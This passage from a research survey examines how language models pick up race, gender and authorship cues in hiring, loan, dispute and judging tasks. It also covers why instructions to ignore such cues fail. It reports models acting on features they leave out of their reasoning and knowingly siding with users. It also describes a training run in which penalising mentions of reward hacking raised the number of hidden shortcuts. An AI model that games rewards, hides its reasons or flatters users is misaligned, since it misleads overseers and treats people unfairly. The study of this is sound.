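AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random résumé from one group above a random one from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier could still identify gender easily, but its performance on ethnicity was at or near chance.

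*Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist or skilled worker, was the most consistent sign of gender. For all three models, the classifier selected it in all 30 runs as a sign of a woman's name. GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* for men and *Fachkraft* for women. The clean-up merged the two gendered forms into *Fach-mann/-frau* but left the already neutral *Fachkraft* unchanged, so the choice between two neutral-looking words still revealed the gender. Gemini instead tended to use *Profi*, short for "professional", in men's résumés. The researchers found no consistent pattern in more familiar stereotypes, such as assertive language for men and caring language for women.

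Deleting the label comes too late in this case because, unlike a name on a finished essay, the applicant's name was in the prompt while the model wrote the résumé. It therefore fails Kilbertus and colleagues' condition for withholding a proxy. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants prevent the problem by leaving their names out when they ask a model to draft a résumé.

The classifier learned the pattern from hundreds of examples with known answers, so a language model screening these résumés might not notice it. The classifier failed on ethnicity, but it counts single words and could have missed cues in phrases or context. Leininger and colleagues also say that recoverable gender is a precondition for discrimination by this route, not direct evidence of it.

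### Do the cues change a decision?

Studies of earlier models found evidence that a person's race can affect a model's output even when the text does not state it. In 2022, Adam and colleagues reported that trained models could identify patients' race from clinical notes with explicit mentions of race removed, although human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing disparities in treatment. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models gave harsher sentences to hypothetical defendants when the prompt quoted tweets in African American English rather than standardised American English, even though the prompts did not state anyone's race.

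Later work has extended both findings, with some exceptions. Lermen and colleagues cite research showing that commercial tools for removing personal details from medical records and chatbot conversations leave enough information for someone with outside knowledge to infer sensitive attributes. They also cite a study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. On dialect, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites a study that found no significant difference between the two dialects when models recommended universities and places to live, so a dialect can affect one kind of decision and not another.

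*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a hiring experiment from Singapore, is the most detailed recent test of both whether models can infer identity from unlabelled text and whether it changes their answers. The researchers collected 100 real job descriptions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each, with no name and a few deliberate weaknesses so that scores had room to rise. They then added four lines about the candidate's languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Chinese man's version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, and a Malay candidate's might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Each job had five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), plus one résumé without the extra lines, which makes 41 per job and 4,100 in all.

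When the researchers asked models to guess the candidate's background from these résumés, F1 scores, averaged across groups, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two volunteers in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. The researchers then removed lines one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, starting with the bare résumé and moving up to fuller versions.

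| Lines present | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender emerges gradually from several weaker cues. In the fall from 0.972 to 0.130, the lower figure describes a résumé with none of the four lines, because the researchers removed languages last. The experiment therefore does not show that deleting only the languages line would hide ethnicity, and it probably would not if the résumé still mentioned a mosque or a Hindu temple.

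### The hiring results

Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models on hiring decisions in two ways. In the direct comparison, a model chose between two résumés that were identical except that one had the added lines, or declared a tie. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted a tie as half a win, so a model that ignored the lines would have a win rate of 50%. In the scoring test, a model scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group received the top score for a job. If the lines made no difference, all 41 résumés would tie and every group would receive the top score every time.

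In the direct comparison, Chinese-associated résumés had a win rate of about 63% across the 100 jobs, Caucasian-associated ones 60%, Malay-associated ones 59% and Indian-associated ones 58%. All four groups beat the résumé without the extra lines, so the models generally chose résumés with the added information, and chose some groups more often than others. The first effect corresponds to the gap from the blind answer, and the second to the gap between two sources. The lines moved the average win rate about 10 points away from 50%, while the gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.5 points per model.

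Different models ranked the eight groups in similar orders. This is stronger evidence than the gap between the best and worst groups, because random differences would also produce a gap. Agreement among the 18 models ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 across the versions of the test, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Chinese men most often came first. Indian candidates did worst in the direct comparison, and Malay women did worst in the scoring test. When models gave scores, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, but in the direct comparison this held only for Chinese and Caucasian candidates.

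The scoring test produced a similar gap between groups, averaging 6.3 points, but the results were much further from the ideal. Résumés from a typical group reached the top mark for only about 30% of jobs. A single point is enough to lose a tie for first place, so this measure magnifies small differences in marks, but it still matters if an employer interviews only the highest-scoring candidates. The prompt told models to use the full range of marks, which might have led them to score identical candidates differently. When the researchers instead told four smaller models to give identical candidates identical scores, the average gap fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 points.

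Asking models for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the gap. It raised the average gap from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the direct comparison, but the gap shrank for nine models and grew for the other nine.

One objection is that the added lines may be relevant to the job, since a recruiter could reasonably prefer a software engineer who had been in a robotics club. Tan and colleagues reply that the order of the ethnic groups was much the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, and that the gap was largest in the mixed ones, where associations between the added lines and the job should matter least. They also repeated the direct comparison with four models on résumés that differed only in the languages line, after excluding jobs that required a particular language. The Chinese version had the highest average win rate for all four models, but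 the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini.

This second test removes the robotics club, but it only partly answers the objection. About three quarters of Singapore's residents are ethnically Chinese, and an employer there might value Mandarin even if the advertisement does not mention it. Part of the advantage could therefore be a judgement about usefulness, and the experiment does not measure how large that part is.

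The résumés are also artificial. A language model wrote them, and the researchers chose stereotyped markers and checked that they were easy to recognise. Real applicants give fainter and more mixed signals. Tan and colleagues therefore present the gaps as a measure of how vulnerable models are to such cues, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

The study also does not establish that inferred ethnicity drove the decisions, because the models guessed ethnicity in response to one prompt and judged candidates in response to another. The results show that models can infer ethnicity from these lines and that the lines change decisions, but a model may have preferred "Mandarin" to "Tamil" without inferring anything about the person. This makes no practical difference to an applicant who loses the interview, but it matters to someone designing a remedy, because an instruction not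 to consider ethnicity would do little if the model never considered it.

### When the user is the source

In a conversation with a chatbot, the source is often the person asking the question. Kearney and colleagues tested whether the way people write affects the answers they receive. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models, from a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed a whole conversation in the prompt, then added a new question with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, such as whether an employer may track the location of a worker's phone. They asked the same questions for everyone and chose ones whose correct answer should not depend on who was asking. A doctor checked the medical questions.

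Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) both gave different answers to different groups of users in all five areas tested: medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. Llama 3's answers to Black and white users differed significantly on a little under half of the 102 medical questions. Chance alone would produce about five such differences at the significance threshold the researchers used. In some areas, the models' answers differed between women and men, or between Black and white users, on more than half of the questions.

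The differences did not all favour the same people. For the same symptoms, both models were generally more likely to advise non-white users to seek medical attention, except for users of mixed ethnicity, and less likely to advise older users to do so. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility. They recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users, but the largest average difference was just over $400. Many of the effects are statistically clear but small. The researchers also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence can most easily change the answer.

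Using real conversations avoids the artificial markers of the Singapore study, but makes it harder to identify what caused the answers to change. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity outright, and Kearney and colleagues did not separate those cases from ones where the only clue was style. Users also talked about different things, and the dataset's organisers had asked many of them to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so a model may have been responding to opinions rather than to dialect or word choice. The statistical analysis adjusted for the type of conversation, but not for what each person said in it. The study is therefore good evidence that an earlier conversation can alter an answer that should stay the same, but weaker evidence that the way someone talks is the reason.

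Kearney and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama2Chat-13B in which researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover a user's age, gender and ethnicity from invented conversations. A successful probe is evidence that the information can be recovered, but that information may not affect the model's answer. To test whether it does, researchers can alter the information inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this in a hiring experiment where college affiliations hinted at race.

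## Can a model disregard a source it has already seen?

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that neutralising a model's internal representation of race significantly reduced the bias caused by the college affiliations. This suggests that the affiliations affected decisions partly through race, not only through the colleges' reputations. But users of commercial models lack the access needed to edit a model's internal activity. They can change only the prompt, and the easiest change is to tell the model to ignore the source.

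### Comparing each answer with a blind one

To test this instruction, Christian and Mazor used 65 short scenarios, each asking for a yes-or-no decision in which "yes" favours the person being judged. They filled in each scenario with every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), making 520 prompts. Another 65 blind prompts left out race and gender and used "they". A template kept the rest of the wording identical. GPT-4.1's log-odds varied between repeats of the same prompt, so the researchers averaged them over 50 calls.

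They then added one of three instructions to the full prompts, telling the model not to discriminate by race or gender, to ignore both, or to say what it would have decided without knowing them. In a fourth variant, the conversation contained the full scenario followed by a correctly redacted copy, presented as the model's own rewrite. The user then asked the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to judge only the copy. The table shows the average distance, in logits, between the answers and the blind ones.

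| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every intervention moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. The most direct request for the blind answer moved them furthest. Even with a clean copy of the scenario, both models' answers were roughly two to three times as far from the blind ones as they were with no instruction.

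Only some of this distance affects decisions. A move from 5 to 9 logits raises the probability of "yes" from 99.3% to 99.99%, which hardly matters to an applicant. But the "if you didn't know" question also made the models much more likely to say "yes" in cases where they said "no" when blind. Christian and Mazor report no control that added the same instructions to the blind prompts, so some of the shift may come from the added wording itself.

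### Smaller group gaps, larger distances

The instructions narrowed the gaps between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two. With the redacted copy, race and gender no longer had a statistically detectable effect on either model's answers.

As in the essay-grading example, an instruction can remove the difference between groups and still move every answer further from the blind one. Averages over scenarios can also hide reversals. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' gender and race, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits. In the same scenario, Qwen slightly favoured women at first, then favoured men by a larger margin when told not to discriminate.

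A regulator comparing approval rates across groups might therefore find the instructions worth using. But giving no instruction was better than any of the four interventions at producing the decision the model would have made from the remaining facts alone.

### Taking the user's side

Christian and Mazor also tested whether models could disregard the fact that one party to a dispute was the user. They wrote 60 disputes, on matters such as shared property, inheritance and child custody, with one paragraph from each party's point of view. The model always saw both paragraphs in full. The researchers varied only the order of the paragraphs and which one was labeled "my side" and which "their side", then asked the model whom it would side with.

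Switching the labels moved support for a position by an average of 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a shift of 9.34 logits would raise support for a position from about 1% when the other party held it to about 99% when the user did. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

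Instructions barely reduced Qwen's bias, which stayed above 11 logits under all of them. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when the user told it to ignore who was asking, or to answer as if it didn't know. But when the user told it not to be sycophantic (biased towards the user), it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

The overcorrection suggests a likely reason for these failures. A model can't unread the label, so it has to estimate how much the label affected its answer and adjust by that amount. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Similarly, people show hindsight bias even when researchers tell them to overcome it.

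Newer models are still poor at this kind of estimate. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answers, then ran both versions to check. In one example, they added a short misleading statement to a simple maths problem. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, but both had predicted their answers would stay the same. Over the whole benchmark, models predicted somewhat better than a simple guess based on their usual behaviour, and the stronger models were not consistently the best predictors.

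Any skill models have at predicting their own behaviour may not come from self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour on nine tests and found a correlation of only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. If models answer "what would you have decided?" from a general idea of how a fair AI system behaves, their answers could easily be more generous than their real blind decisions. Neither study tested that explanation on Christian and Mazor's scenarios.

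### Asking a fresh copy

A model does not have to estimate its blind answer if it can obtain it. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model, a procedure they call self-calling. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives the full scenario, including race and gender.
2. It writes a version without them and sends it through the tool.
3. A fresh copy, which can't see the original conversation, answers the redacted prompt.
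4. The first model reads that answer and then gives its own.

Nobody told the models when to use the tool. Without an instruction about bias, Qwen used it 0% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, they used it 8% and 35% of the time, respectively. The instruction "Do not discriminate" produced almost no calls, perhaps because it doesn't suggest imagining what they would decide without that knowledge.

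The models' redactions were often incomplete. Under the "ignore" and "if you didn't know" instructions, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% and 18% of them, respectively. Qwen left such pronouns in 78% and 65%, and sometimes stated the person's race or gender outright. Some calls also left out the question, even though the fresh copy could not read the earlier conversation.

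To test whether models accept a blind answer when these mistakes are removed, the researchers supplied correct redactions and the fresh copy's replies themselves. Both models mostly followed the replies. The models' answers were closer to the blind ones than with any other intervention or with none, and they no longer showed a significant preference for any race or gender.

The disputes were harder. Qwen almost never called the tool, and GPT-4.1's calls often left out information the copy needed. The researchers again supplied the blind answers, this time by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

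| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode a blind answer that went against the user | 11% | 24% |
| Overrode a blind answer that favoured the user | 6% | 17% |

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen an unbiased answer and still sided with the user. This conclusion calls for some caution because GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the blind answers that favoured the user (second row of the table). Many of its overrides must therefore have had other causes, and only the difference of 7 points is evidence of favouritism. The remaining bias towards the user was still significant, though much smaller than under the instructions alone.

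Self-calling takes extra computing time, but it leaves a record of the redacted prompt, the blind answer and the final answer, so anyone can check whether the model overrode its copy. A developer who can already redact a prompt correctly could more simply use the fresh copy's answer and leave the first model out. Self-calling is thus a way of deleting the label, and its success does not show that a model can disregard something it has read. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison with fresh answers as part of a training reward.

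The scenarios also made redaction unusually easy. Race and gender appeared only in a few stated words and the pronouns, and the template kept everything else the same across all eight versions. Removing those words made the versions identical, so the fresh copy could not treat them differently. Real applicants would have written different letters, and redaction would still leave each one's dialect, hobbies and choice of words. The experiment shows that removal works better than instruction when removal is complete, but not that redaction is enough for natural text.

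### Publishers and sellers

Instructions also failed in a test with real articles and named publishers. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly small ones. GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4 were among the more capable. The researchers first showed each model pairs of news stories or research abstracts that said the same thing in different words, and attributed them to different outlets or journals. For shopping sites, they used identical product listings. They tried every pairing of sources, so a model that judged only content would choose each source about half the time.

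Most of the larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across models but varied by subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine, but 19% if it was computer vision. That looks more like a judgement about expertise than a fixed preference for a famous name.

The models' stated preferences about sources did not reliably match their choices, and a model that misdescribes its own preferences will have difficulty correcting for them. Khan and colleagues also asked the models to rank the sources directly, and how closely these rankings matched the choices varied widely. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles.

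The news case study used AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model saw three articles, one from each group, and chose the one that best met journalistic standards. Khan and colleagues tested this with the outlets hidden, the outlets shown, and the outlet labels swapped between articles in three ways. They also tested it with the outlets shown and an instruction that began "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and told the model to focus on balance and evidence.

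Showing the outlets substantially changed the larger models' choices, and most of these models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the labels were swapped, articles from right-leaning outlets did better if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Much of what might have looked like a preference for the articles' politics was therefore a response to the outlet's name. The instruction did little to reduce the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and in some cases it increased their share of the choices.

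The models did not set aside their source preferences when the user told them to. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether those preferences are desirable, and an outlet's record can be a fair reason to trust an article.

The same models followed instructions much better in the second case study. Khan and colleagues gave them 59,375 snapshots of products on Amazon's French, German and American sites, each available from several sellers, and asked them to pick a seller for a client. GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time with no guidance and 70% of the time when told to decide on price. When told to decide on delivery speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%.

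Khan and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, because steering a preference is a different task from ignoring one. Price and delivery time are in the prompt, so a model told to use them can compare the numbers. To ignore a newspaper's reputation, the model would have to work out how much weight it gives that reputation, which isn't written anywhere, and then subtract it. The Amazon sellers were also mostly little-known businesses, so the models probably had few existing preferences to overcome.

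### Why instructions once looked more effective

An earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), was much more encouraging. The researchers wrote 70 scenarios, 65 of which Christian and Mazor later used, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60.

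One of the most effective instructions that Tamkin and colleagues tested closely resembles the "if you didn't know" question. They told the model that it was seeing the full profile because of a technical quirk, and that it should make the decision it would have made from a redacted version. The average difference between groups fell to about 0.15 logits, enough to move a 50% probability to about 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the instruction had not distorted the decisions.

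Much of the disagreement with the later study arises because the two studies measured different things. Tamkin and colleagues had no blind answers, so they compared groups with one another and compared new answers with old ones that already reflected race and gender. A correlation also can't detect a uniform shift, because adding 3 logits to every answer would leave it at 100%. Their results are therefore compatible with answers that moved far from the blind ones. Christian and Mazor also found that instructions reduced group differences, though less completely.

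The older prompts had defects too. A language model had filled in the details for each combination of age, race and gender, and it had also changed other words. Christian and Mazor checked sets of prompts that should have differed only in race, and found other differences in 91% of them. In a military recruitment scenario, a 60-year-old white woman was "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman was "young". Such differences may explain some of the measured bias and some of its apparent reduction. The two studies also used different models and different wording, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

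Anti-bias instructions that narrow group gaps in simple tests may not keep them small in more realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models showed little bias when the hiring prompts were short and simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same instructions, interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

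### Newer reasoning models

One might expect reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to take more care in following an instruction to ignore something. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series and Anthropic's Claude series on a task with a known correct answer. A model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. It saw one chip and was given another participant's report of the colour of a second. It then estimated the probability that the report was true, where 0.5 meant that the report carried no information. Only the description of the participant changed, for instance from "another participant" to "a Black male professor".

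The bias was mostly in refusals to judge. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna gave exactly 0.5, and so discarded the report, for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did make an estimate, it rated the Black participants as slightly more trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports from white participants more often than those from Black participants.

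Arnold and colleagues then told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. Without that instruction, Luna at low effort discarded 34% of reports from Black participants and 13% from white ones. With it, the model discarded 63% to 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. The instruction changed the model's behaviour even when there was no description to ignore, which supports the suspicion that added wording accounts for some of the distance in Christian and Mazor's results.

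More reasoning did not reduce Luna's bias. Describing a participant as Black raised the chance that Luna would discard the report by 21 percentage points at low reasoning effort and 39 at high effort.

A similar problem appears when the knowledge comes from training instead of the prompt. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. Some of the 477 questions were about events the models had probably seen in training, and others were about events after their training data ended. If the models could set their knowledge aside, they should have done equally well on both. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy.

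The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not cover it. The two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. The three reasoning models retained a larger gap than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064), even though only about 1% of their written explanations referred to anything after the cut-off date. Knowing how an event turned out is different from knowing who wrote a text, so these results are only indirect evidence about sources.

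## If the reasoning never mentions the source, has the source stopped mattering?

The reasoning models in the forecasting study used knowledge the researchers had told them to ignore, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Similarly, keeping a source out of the chain of thought may leave its effect on the answer unchanged.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the prompt P influences the answer A through the written chain of thought C (P → C → A), and unfaithful if the prompt also affects the answer directly (P → A). One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably answered directly from the prompt and added the reasoning afterwards as a justification.

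A judge biased by the source can still pass a test of whether changing its written reasoning changes its answer. If the label "a person from China" leads the judge to criticise the Taiwan argument, and the criticism lowers the score, then changing the criticism would change the score, even though the label caused the criticism.

### Swapping the source and reading the explanation

A source swap can detect a source's influence even when the reasoning never mentions it, because the test does not rely on the model's explanation of its answer. If the answer changes, the researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the source.

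*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) applies this test to LLM judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged pairs in which one response was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown". Swapping the labels produced an 18-percentage-point change in how often it chose the first response, but none of its justifications acknowledged the label. Swapping "human" and "unknown" produced a 7-point change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same figures and also finds that authorship labels had more influence in creative writing, while a label giving the response's date had more influence on factual questions.

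Earlier research mostly used hints, clues in a prompt that point towards a particular answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) traces the work back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt could influence models without appearing in their reasoning. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

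More recent measurements depend heavily on whether the researcher reads the model's reasoning or only its final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. Someone who read only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the model never mentioned the hints.

The same study found that models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking. However, its two methods of detecting acknowledgement gave different overall rates, 69.7% and 82.6%. The gap was 43 points on sycophancy hints, where the user is the source, so the measurement is especially uncertain for the kind of hint closest to source bias.

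### Searching for unmentioned biases

All these tests require someone to guess in advance what might influence the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. They tested seven models on three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and deciding on 1,500 synthetic university applications. Their procedure has five steps:

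1. A language model reads 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might sway a biased reader, such as religion or tone.
2. A model writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature. Another model checks a sample of the pairs, and the procedure drops features whose versions often differ in other important ways.
3. The procedure drops any feature that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.
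4. The tested model judges both versions in growing batches. If it cites the feature in more than 30% of the pairs where its decision flips, the procedure drops that feature too.
5. A statistical test checks whether the flips favour one version more often than chance would explain. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of features under test grows.

The size of a bias is the difference between the acceptance rates for the two versions. For example, if the model accepts only version A in 70 of 1,000 pairs and only version B in 30, the difference is 4 percentage points. Some of these flips are random, since the model judges each version only once, but random flips should favour the two versions about equally.

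The quality check removed 42% of the candidate features. For instance, in the pairs meant to test school prestige, one résumé might have a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree from a community college, so a preference for the first could have reflected the level of the degree rather than the prestige of the school.

The table shows the influences that remained. A feature counts as "unmentioned" if the model cited it in at most 30% of flipped pairs, so the model may still have cited it in some of them.

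| Task | What the models favoured | Models affected | Difference in acceptance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
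| Loans | Proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

About a third of the 95% confidence intervals include zero, so some individual estimates are uncertain. The consistent direction of the effects is stronger evidence, since every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

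Proficient English and formal tone are source cues, so deleting the author's name would not remove them. Whether they appear in a model's reasoning depends partly on the task. English proficiency affected loan decisions but was largely absent from the reasoning. In a follow-up test on hiring, its effect was much larger, at 21.5 points, and it appeared in the reasoning in 79% of responses.

### How the explanations hide the difference

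One of the loan applications came from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When the applicant was African American, it described the same figure as a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Across 1,490 pairs of applications, the approval rate was 6 percentage points higher for the minority version, and the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs where the decision changed.

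It is sensible both to question a janitor's six-figure income and to count a high income in an applicant's favour, so a reviewer who read only one of the two files would have little reason to suspect that ethnicity had mattered. As with the Taiwan ratings, the evidence of bias comes from the imbalance across many pairs.

To check their procedure, the researchers also gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, secret biases by telling it to let a feature decide the outcome but never to mention that feature or anything related to it. The procedure detected 34 of 40 such biases, so in most cases the model acted on a factor while largely keeping it out of its reasoning. This does not show what would happen if a developer only asked a model not to mention the source, since these prompts also told the model to use the feature.

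The procedure misses biases that nobody proposes. It also relies on GPT-5-mini to decide whether the reasoning cited a feature, and the model can get this wrong. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 test cases, and it can overlook a coded reference, such as praise for an activity associated with one group. An unmentioned influence may also be legitimate, and a person still has to decide whether it is.

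### Do some models disclose more?

Reasoning models do seem to acknowledge obvious cues more often. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged the influence of cues such as a Stanford professor's suggested answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for non-reasoning models.

This advantage disappeared on loan applications. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but not the same reasoning training. Of the features with a statistically significant effect, the procedure excluded 97.0% for QwQ and 97.2% for Qwen because the models had mentioned them. Each model had three unmentioned biases left. Both favoured ethnic minorities, but QwQ also favoured women and Qwen favoured a formal tone.

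Most of the features that changed these models' decisions therefore appeared in their reasoning, and the few exceptions all concerned ethnicity, gender or style. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one task, so it is weak evidence about reasoning training in general. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise and report an artificial cue more easily than an association it learned in training.

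Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, discussed demographic factors much more often than the other models. It cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes inferred an applicant's ethnicity from a surname and wrote that the applicant "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it tended to mention demographic factors and call them irrelevant.

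Grok's list of unmentioned biases is shorter only partly because Grok mentions biases openly. The other six models had 30 unmentioned biases between them, and Grok shared three. Of the remaining 27, the procedure removed ten because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effect was not statistically significant. The researchers say that the underlying biases still exist in Grok, but the procedure dropped the race-related feature before testing its effect. Grok's frequent mentions of race therefore do not establish how much race changed its decisions, and calling race irrelevant does not prove that it had no effect.

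### What happens when training punishes the mention?

A developer might try to stop a model from mentioning the source by penalising such mentions during training. An accident Google disclosed in October 2026 suggests how this could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

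According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

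The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them.

The result concerns shortcuts in general, so applying it to source bias is an inference. Shortcuts raised the model's score, which created an incentive to keep them. A bias against an author's nationality may not raise the score. But a penalty only for mentioning nationality creates no incentive to remove the bias either, since a biased decision avoids the penalty if the explanation leaves nationality out.

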